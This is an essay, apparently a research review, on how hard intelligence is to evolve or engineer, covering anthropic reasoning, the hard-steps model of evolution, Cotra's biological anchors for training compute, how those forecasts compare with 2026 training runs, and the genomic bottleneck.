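The main complaint against the Self-Sampling Assumption is that it doesn't specify the reference class. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If your reference class is everyone God created, you were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. If the class contains only people who find themselves in the first ten rooms, you were certain to be in one of them either way, so the probability stays at one half.

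The choice of which beings to count as observers matters just as much for intelligence. Suppose that animals are equally common on every living planet and that we count them as observers. An observer who can do philosophy is then ten million times rarer if Hard is true than if Non-hard is true, so the fact that we can do philosophy supports Non-hard. The neutral result holds only if we don't count animals as observers.

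Something like the assumption still seems necessary. *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias*, points to theories of a universe so large that every possible observation is made by some freak observer somewhere. We can test such a theory only by asking what observers would typically see.

Critics of the Self-Indication Assumption object that it settles questions of fact almost without evidence. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if everything scientists had learned made Hard a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard, a follower of the assumption should still be willing to risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting on Non-hard. Under the assumption, anyone who gives the slightest chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us must also become certain of it. Philosophers have used the assumption to escape the Doomsday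 Argument, which infers from our place in the sequence of human births that humanity will probably end fairly soon. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković examined several arguments for the assumption and judged them all flawed or inconclusive.

Resting a forecast about AI on the Self-Indication Assumption alone would be unwise while the dispute remains open. Evidence that also counts under the Self-Sampling Assumption is more useful.

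### Traits that our existence didn't require

Echolocation illustrates how we can estimate how easily a trait evolves when our existence doesn't depend on it. Suppose we give even odds to two hypotheses, that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent of planets with observers like us or that it evolves on all of them. Human beings don't descend from echolocating animals, so our existence didn't guarantee that we would find any. Finding some moves the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis.

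Shulman and Bostrom apply this reasoning to intelligence through convergent evolution, the separate evolution of a similar trait in different lineages. Our existence guarantees that our own lineage evolved intelligence, but not that any other did. Yet octopuses and crows both learn, remember and use tools. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and the ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. If evolving tool use from that wormlike creature had required a one-in-a-billion accident, we should expect only our own lineage to have done it.

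The most serious gap in this inference is that all these animals descend from a worm that already had a nervous system. A shared inheritance can make a trait look easier to evolve than it was. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of early nerve cells may likewise have made later intelligence possible, and that feature could have been a fluke. If comb jellies evolved their neurons separately, which is still unclear, the neuron itself is less likely to have been the fluke, but a particular way of wiring neurons together could still have been one.

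The methods behind animal intelligence also may not scale up to human intelligence. Chess programs beat the best human players long before any program could hold a conversation, and nobody could turn a chess program into one that could converse. If a crow's brain works by methods that can't be extended to human intelligence, then the evolution of crows tells us little about how hard it is to evolve people.

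The fact that no other animal has reached human-level intelligence is only weak evidence that the last stretch is hard, because the first species to get there may prevent the next. People have driven many species to extinction, and they occupy the niche that another toolmaker would need. Shulman is left with three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the common ancestor's nervous system was lucky, or there is a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and people. The dates of evolutionary events are relevant to the third possibility.

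### Locks and the time left on Earth

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that human beings had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) sets out his reasoning. The time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence depends on biology, and a star's lifetime depends on physics, so it would be a coincidence if the two were similar. If evolution typically needed much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet. Carter concluded that it typically needs much longer than a star lasts, so that on nearly every planet the star burns out before intelligence evolves, and the rare successes tend to come late.

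He attributed the long wait to a few hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defined a hard step as one that is essential for intelligent observers but unlikely to happen in the time available. The economist Robin Hanson compared such steps to locks. Suppose burglars have an hour to open three locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks take ten hours, a hundred hours and a million years on average, and we hear only from burglars who succeed. Those burglars will have spent about a quarter of an hour on each lock, with about a quarter of an hour to spare. We can't tell from their times which lock was hardest, but the time left over is a clue to how many hard locks there were.

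Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the general formula. If *n* hard steps all happen within a habitable period *t*ₕ, the average date of step number *m* is

⟨tₘ⟩ = m tₕ / (n + 1)

When four steps all happen within 5.7 billion years, they fall on average at 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years, leaving 1.1 billion years. The steps in such histories are spread at random over the period, so the chance that all *n* fall in the first four fifths is 0.8ⁿ, or 33 per cent for five steps, 21 per cent for seven and about 1 per cent for twenty. Carter at first allowed one or two steps because he thought Earth would remain habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily. Later studies found that the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about a billion years, which puts us roughly four fifths of the way through the habitable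 period and allows more steps. Carter later raised his estimate to five or six.

The model limits the number of hard steps but puts little constraint on how hard each one was. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) proved that the observed dates keep a fixed, non-zero likelihood even as the expected waiting times grow without limit. Their prior gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of waiting time, from a bacterium's division time to immensely long waits. They concluded that the expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The possibility of such long waits comes largely from the prior, because the dates can't distinguish a wait of a trillion years from a far longer one.

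For an engineer, when the hard steps occurred matters more than how many there were, because nobody who builds an AI has to invent the genetic code or the complex cell. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. In the dart picture, if there were five hard steps and the last one produced human beings, the chance that any of the other four also fell within those 6 million years is about half a per cent. For the 600 million years since the first neurons, the chance is 44 per cent, so a hard step could well have occurred somewhere in the history of brains.

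Two complications weaken even this. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall modeled disasters that can undo a step and found that hard steps may then come quickly or in clusters, so earlier counts may be too low. Shulman and Bostrom raise the possibility that nervous systems evolve easily, but the first kind to appear takes over and most kinds can never lead to human intelligence. Planets where human intelligence evolves would then be rare, but the dates of the evolutionary steps wouldn't reveal this. Octopuses and crows wouldn't reveal it either, because they inherited the same kind of nervous system as we did.

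### Was evolution unlucky or only slow?

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the complex cell, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are called improbable mainly because each apparently happened only once, but an event can look unique for other reasons. The first lineage to make an innovation may crowd out later ones, or change the environment so that no other lineage can repeat it, as photosynthesis did when it filled the air with oxygen. Other lineages may also have made the same innovation and died out without a trace.

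Their best example is a small amoeba called *Paulinella*. More than a billion years ago, the ancestors of algae and land plants turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis. Biologists long thought that complex cells had done this only once, but *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly know nothing about them.

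Mills and colleagues propose that human intelligence evolved late because atmospheric oxygen rose slowly. People can't live permanently in air with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, roughly 9 per cent of Earth's history. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

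Hanson replied in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, that any single event may well have waited for oxygen, but this doesn't explain the overall pattern. The great changes are spaced roughly evenly, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern, which seems a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. We also see no sign of civilisations elsewhere, which is surprising if they are likely to arise.

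Watson accepts the delays but still thinks evolution had to pass through hard steps. He adds to the model a total of 1.5 billion years in which no further step could happen, because the planet was still adjusting to the previous one. The number of hard steps that best fits then drops from four to between two and three. His candidates for these steps are photosynthesis, the complex cell and the emergence of human beings. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich air should be common on old, Earth-like planets with life around other stars, whereas Watson expects that astronomers will almost certainly find no planets with such air.

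For AI, these views differ less than they seem to, because engineers don't need to wait for oxygen, photosynthesis or complex cells. The disagreement that matters is over the human step. Watson considers it unlikely because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues answer that other animals use tools, solve problems and learn socially to some degree, and that our ancestors' rivals may have come close before we displaced them. Still, oxygen can't explain why humans took 400 million years to appear after the air became breathable for them.

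### Does success in building AI count as evidence?

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that so many failed predictions should make people revise their beliefs significantly. By the same reasoning, successes must be evidence that intelligence is easier to find than people feared.

Such evidence has an advantage over our own existence, because no selection effect guarantees it. People could have evolved in a world where every attempt at AI stalled at simple games. Suppose that engineers had an 80 per cent chance of reaching today's results if workable designs for intelligence are common, and a 10 per cent chance if they are rare. Their success then multiplies the odds that workable designs are common by eight, whereas the existence of human beings, under self-sampling, leaves those odds unchanged. The percentages are guesses, but any plausible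 ones would also raise the odds. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that computer scientists study how easily ordinary programming can reproduce what evolution produced.

The evidence from convergent evolution couldn't rule out the possibility that intelligence depends on a fluke in the biology of early neurons. AI systems produced the machine proofs of 2026 without that biology, so such a fluke can't be essential, at least for doing mathematics.

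But engineers didn't start from scratch. They took the idea of a network from brains, so if evolution was lucky to arrive at networks, engineers may have benefited from that luck. They also trained their systems on an enormous amount of human writing, which exists only because intelligence had already evolved. And every intermediate animal in evolution had to survive, so a design that engineers reach easily might still be almost impossible to evolve. Success in AI is therefore strong evidence that engineers can find intelligence when they start from what people already know, but much weaker evidence that evolution was bound to find it. A better test would be whether a program could reach similar abilities from a random start, without human writing or a network modelled on nerves.

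## How much computation does nature's example say is needed?

Even engineers who knew how to design a mind would need a computer powerful enough to train and run it. Several researchers have used biological anchors to estimate how much computation this would take. These anchors are quantities measured or estimated in nature, such as the number of signals that pass between the brain's neurons each second.

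A brain's computing speed, in FLOP/s, is a guide to the speed of computer that could run an AI. The total computation that a brain does while growing up, or that all brains have done since the first neurons, is a guide to how many FLOP it could take to train one.

### How fast is a brain?

In the 1970s Moravec was programming a vehicle to use a television camera to find its way around obstacles. The program took several minutes to process each picture. He blamed the computer, a PDP-10, then the standard machine for AI research, and worked out how far it fell short of human vision.

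The optic nerve contains about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a picture made of a million dots. Neurons near the retina perform simple operations on this picture, such as subtracting the average brightness around each dot to bring out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, so he assumed it performs a thousand of them on every picture. At ten pictures a second, that makes 10,000 operations a second. A carefully written program on the PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one operation, so the computer was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million.

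Moravec then cut the figure to 100,000, because a program needn't apply every operation to every part of every picture. He made a separate estimate from neurons. Forty billion neurons that can each switch between firing and silence a thousand times a second could produce 40 trillion bits a second, compared with at most 10 million for the PDP-10. That is a factor of 4 million, which he rounded to "about a million". The price of electronics was falling steeply, so he expected that within about ten years a million dollars would buy the computing power needed.

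John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, replied sceptically to an earlier version of the essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the field's existing ideas could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He believed that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, though he allowed that a million-fold increase in processing power might be part of the shortest path.

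His best argument was that a slow computer can do the same work as a fast one if given more time. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations to one picture in just under two days (160,000 seconds), and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model, the KL-10, would take about nine hours. If speed had been the only thing missing, a program could have made sense of one picture overnight, but nobody knew which thousand operations to program.

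Moravec had a reason to want faster computers anyway, because slow machines hold up the search for ideas. He often had to spend hours processing dozens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped, so he couldn't reasonably try anything that made the program ten times slower. Later history supports both men. No human-level machine appeared in the 1980s, but Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI computing, points out that many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to use them.

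A PDP-10 carried out roughly a million instructions a second, so a billion-fold improvement would have meant about 10¹⁵. A much more careful modern estimate gives the same figure. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software.

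Carlsmith relied most on counting what the brain's parts do. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on about 0.1 to 2 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of one signal, it needs 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in all. Carlsmith considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

The computation needed depends on how much of a cell's biology matters to thought. By the figures Shulman and Bostrom use, an electrically realistic model of one neuron needs 1.2 million FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. A model that also divides each neuron into many compartments needs a thousand to ten thousand times more, or 10²⁰ to 10²¹ for the brain. Some experts Carlsmith spoke to doubted that his range was high enough, but he found the arguments for lower numbers stronger.

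Moravec's comparison uses another method, which estimates the computation needed to match the whole brain by scaling up from a part whose job machines can already do. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because nobody is sure what the whole visual cortex does and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He also briefly discussed a method that infers computing capacity from how much information the parts of the brain can send one another.

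Physics puts an upper limit on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Jared Kaplan discussed with Carlsmith in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, but he gives a less than 10 per cent chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

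All these figures describe a computer that would be big enough, and a program better than the brain's might need far less. In 2020, about $100,000 bought ten chips that together ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but nobody had a program that could create a mind with them. Memory can also be a tighter limit than speed. Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapse strengths, more than he had, so the program had to rebuild the brain's anatomy at every time step.

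### A childhood's worth of computation

Running a trained network takes much less computation than training it. ResNet-152, a program that classifies images, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture, but its training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. A brain learns while it runs, so the computation needed to train it is its computing speed multiplied by the time it takes to grow up.

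Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used his work to estimate what it would take to train "transformative AI", or TAI. Her lifetime anchor runs from birth to the age of 32, which is about a billion seconds. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed, this gives

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

His range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives totals from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Counting only up to age 18 instead of 32 would lower these totals by less than half, a trivial difference compared with the uncertainty about speed.

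Epoch AI's guide to the report gives a starting figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for the lifetime anchor and a final median of 10²⁸. The starting figure is a thousand times what multiplication alone gives, presumably because the algorithms of 2020 learned less efficiently than children. Cotra raised it again because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because she thought that if so little computation were enough, somebody would probably have noticed and built the machine already.

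### Running evolution again

A newborn's brain has structure that natural selection produced. The lifetime anchor leaves out the computation that went into producing this structure, while the evolution anchor includes it by adding up the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate those nervous systems. They counted neurons rather than animals, because a program that evolves minds has to let each candidate brain develop and learn before testing it. They took the roughly 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time and assumed that each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, although most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. Our own ancestors hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer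 than 10 million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons among them.

They then imagined simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, which means running a billion times faster than life. The required speed is 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × the operations per second needed to simulate one neuron in real time. Multiplying that speed by the roughly 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives the total number of operations.

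| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic neuron with many compartments | 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. It would allow each neuron one arithmetic operation every 17 minutes, so it is probably a slip. Correcting it to 10³⁴ supports their claim that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. The fastest computer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and they assumed that ordinary computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate leads to about 10³¹ FLOP/s,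 which would just reach the printed lower bound but falls well short of the corrected one.

The total doesn't depend on the one-year deadline. A ten-year run would need only 10³³ FLOP/s but would still take 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. That total is close to Cotra's evolution anchor of about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons. Over 600 million years, her total works out to about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal.

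The agreement is partly luck. Shulman and Bostrom assume about thirty times as many neurons and a longer history, but the lowest estimate in their table assumes much less computation per neuron. Their other estimates are between a thousand and ten billion times higher.

All these totals could be far too high, because evolution was not a directed search for intelligence. Much of it consisted of contests between parasites and immune systems, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. An engineer could avoid all this, which Shulman and Bostrom say might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But the totals cover only one planet, so they would be too low if intelligence arose here by a fluke.

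### Cotra's six anchors

The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of more than a trillion, and Cotra put most of her weight between them. She asked how much computation it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did once many copies of it were running. Four of her anchors assume that such a model would run at roughly the speed of a brain. For these she used the formula

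Training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a model that reads, that much data is three or four words. P is the number of parameters, and training requires KPᵅ rounds of feedback, a number that rises with P. H, the effective horizon, is the length of each round in subjective seconds.

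The horizon is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The next word or two may be enough for a model learning to write grammatical English, but if it is learning to run a company, the result of a decision may take years to appear. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought models with short horizons could do a lot of useful work, such as answering customers' calls and writing routine code. But natural selection acted on our ancestors over whole generations, so the abilities it produced might take long horizons to learn.

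She set F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. If training takes one round per parameter and each round lasts 30 subjective seconds, the total is 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP, and the model gets nearly 300 million years of experience.

The genome anchor uses the same brain-like speed and a horizon of several years, but sets the model's parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, which is under a billion. Epoch AI lists the medians and weights as follows.

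| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much work as a brain does by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Each round lasts from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Medium horizon | Each round lasts from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Each round lasts from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
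| Evolution | Training takes as much work as all nervous systems have done | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | All six anchors are much too low | n/a | 10% |

To estimate dates, Cotra also had to forecast how much computation developers could afford. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and the amount needed to halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. She capped spending on one training run at 1 per cent of the largest country's economic output. These assumptions gave a chance of about 8 per cent that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. Her median estimate was 2050.

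### Is computation the right thing to count?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount measured in a brain can't predict the amount a computer needs. A goose and an airliner both burn fuel to cross an ocean, but nobody could calculate how much fuel the airliner needs from how much the goose eats. As Scott Alexander (2026) recounts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Yudkowsky also expected some new approach to make the calculations irrelevant. Between 1900 and 1920, aeroplanes went from something nobody could build to something many people could, and a steady trend in efficiency doesn't describe that change well.

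Alexander answers that no such break had occurred by 2026, and that progress had mostly come in measurable steps from more computation and better algorithms. This counts against Yudkowsky's prediction but not against his objection to the anchors, because computation can be a good measure of progress in machines even if brains are a bad guide to how much computation machines need.

Holden Karnofsky defended the method on more modest grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the estimates useful for setting limits on the date. The evolution anchor suits this use best, because if repeating all of evolution's work would be enough, any method that improves on blind selection should need less computation.

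Even as a limit, though, the evolution anchor is incomplete because it counts only brains. An animal also needs a body and a world to act in, which nature provided without any computation. A program that evolves minds has to simulate both, and simulating a world down to its molecules would take far more computation than simulating the brains. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that they left this computation out. They doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature, and they suggest artificial worlds that reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes. A test in such a world might even take less computation than simulating a whole life.

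Leaving out the computation needed to simulate an environment was largely right for mathematics and writing, since developers have trained models on text and on problems with answers that a program can check. A robot that has to handle wet rope or loose soil needs either a good simulation or a lot of time in the real world, so the omitted computation or training time could still be large.

### Training runs since 2020

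GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, a tenth of the unadjusted lifetime figure. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. AI companies have since kept most of these totals secret, but in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of these models advanced the state of the art.

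The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*. The largest models may have used more computation. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov worked from a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0.

These totals are about a million times smaller than the short-horizon anchor and 10¹⁵ times smaller than the evolution anchor. But Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, and Alexander cites Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year. Over six years that is a factor of about 700, so a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would be equivalent to roughly 7 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 algorithms. That is slightly above Cotra's lifetime anchor and more than a thousand times below her short-horizon anchor.

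Algorithms are also the main reason Cotra's dates were too late. Most forecasts in early 2026 put human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander traces the difference to Cotra's expectation that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, when the actual rate was about 200 per cent. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. Overall, she expected the effective computation behind the best models to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times. Over six years, those rates compound to factors of about 2,200 and 1.5 million.

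Cotra's low figure came mainly from a study of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, newer programs could match its performance with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because she thought a transformative model would be harder to improve than a narrow one with a clear score. Later research found that the rate of improvement can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Tests on small models may also understate the progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves about 10 per cent of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient.

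Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this weakness early, although he thought the forecast depended mostly on whether computer chips would keep improving. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth rates into a version of the model Davidson published in 2023, which moved the predicted date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

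The anchors had surprisingly little effect on the dates. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. The growth rate matters more because the gap is so large. Getting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵ takes about 22 years if growth is 3.6 times a year and about 12 years if it is 10.7 times. At the faster rate, an anchor that is a thousand times too high delays the forecast date by only three years. A correct date would therefore have been weak evidence that the forecast's anchors were right.

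### Which anchors does the outcome favour?

The lifetime anchor is the closest of the six to the amount of computation developers have actually used, and Cotra gave it the lowest weight. The medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors look much too high as estimates of the computation needed to reach today's abilities. The evolution anchor may still be correct as an upper limit, because finding a method that needs less computation doesn't show that one using more would have failed.

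The short-horizon anchor is harder to judge. Alexander rules it out because AI systems already do most tasks that take people seconds, without yet amounting to human-level AI. But this treats the horizon as the length of a task, whereas Cotra defined it as how long it takes during training to find out whether a change to the model is good or bad. Language models learn first by predicting the next word, about as short a horizon as possible, and they can now do jobs that take a person many hours. Short rounds of feedback can evidently teach skills that are useful over much longer periods. The computation required would have been far less than 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, unless algorithms have since improved much faster than threefold a year. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders generally overestimate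 the computation used to train Claude. That is some reason to think algorithms have improved faster, since they must explain more of the models' progress if the models used less computation. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would achieve as much as 10³² FLOP in 2020.

None of this properly tests the lifetime anchor, whose range is so wide that it could hardly have failed. Carlsmith's plausible speeds for the brain give totals from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, which covers everything from GPT-3 to most of the Claude models of 2026. Today's models also can't do some things a 32-year-old can, especially with her hands, and nobody knows whether those abilities will take twice as much computation or a million times as much.

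The amount of computation is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Two systems that have done the same number of operations can differ in ability, much as two people of the same age can. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, that predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability because the later stage, in which a model learns from rewards, had improved them by different amounts.

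Just as the lifetime anchor leaves out evolution, the total for a training run leaves out the experiments that led to the model's design and the thinking of everyone who wrote the text it learned from. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each of their brains had done 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would be 10³⁵ FLOP, a billion times more than the training run used.

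## How much of the brain's design is written in the genome?

A child inherits nearly all of her brain's inborn structure through her genome, so the genome's size limits how much of that structure there can be. The human genome has 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, which is about the capacity of a compact disc.

A list of the brain's connections would be much longer. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so naming the target of every synapse takes

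10¹⁴ synapses × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

or 450 terabytes, nearly 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. Softer assumptions narrow the gap without closing it. Neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, and choosing among 10,000 neighbours takes only about 13 bits, but the list would still be some 200,000 times too long. *Lost in translation* mentions an estimate that allows just one bit per synapse. Even that comes to 16,000 times the genome's capacity, with no letters left over for the rest of the body.

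The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, called this limit the genomic bottleneck. Some animals have too few neurons for it to matter. A roundworm has 302, and recording whether each possible connection exists would take about 91,000 bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put the worm's genome at about 200 million bits, which is more than enough. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

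A human genome can't contain such a table, so it must contain rules for growing a brain. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. A growing fibre can also find the right kind of neuron by the molecules on its surface. Other rules can leave the details to experience. Zador's example is the instruction to take the rules of Go and find the network that plays it best, which fits in a sentence but takes an enormous amount of work to follow. Turing made a similar argument in 1948, that a largely random, trainable cortex would need few genes.

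### Behaviour that animals don't have to learn

Zador thinks most animal behaviour isn't learned. He began by noting that artificial neural networks needed far more labelled examples than a child could get. One program that answered questions about pictures had trained on more than 10 million. To get that many in a year, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night. Many AI researchers inferred that children must have a powerful way of learning without labels.

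Many animals are competent too early for any learning method to explain their skill. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Natural selection should favour such early competence. If one species has 98 per cent of its adult skill at birth and a rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, more of the rival's young will die in that month. Learning is worth the delay when the world varies too much for a fixed habit. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

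Zador also suggests that the bottleneck may be useful. A genome too small to specify detailed wiring can pass on only general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so ours could have been bigger. This is weak evidence, because most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences that have little to do with its design.

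### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador and Alexei Koulakov, tested the idea with artificial networks. A large network, representing the brain, performs a task, and a much smaller one represents the genome. Each unit in the large network has a label made of binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark a neuron's surface. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair sets all the large network's weights.

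The researchers first trained the large network briefly on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They put the small network's imperfect copy of the weights back into the large network and repeated the cycle 500 times. By the end, the small network could generate weights that let the large one read most digits correctly without further training. The same method worked on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten categories.

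| Task | Compression | Random weights | Generated weights, before training | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 10% | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 10% | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 10% | 76% | 89% |

At 322-fold compression, 1,973 parameters generated a network with 636,010 parameters. Shuffling the generated weights reduced the score to chance, so the network's skill depended on which units were connected, not just on the overall mix of strong and weak connections. In the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million parameters, compressed roughly 3,500-fold, played almost as well from its first game as a fully trained one.

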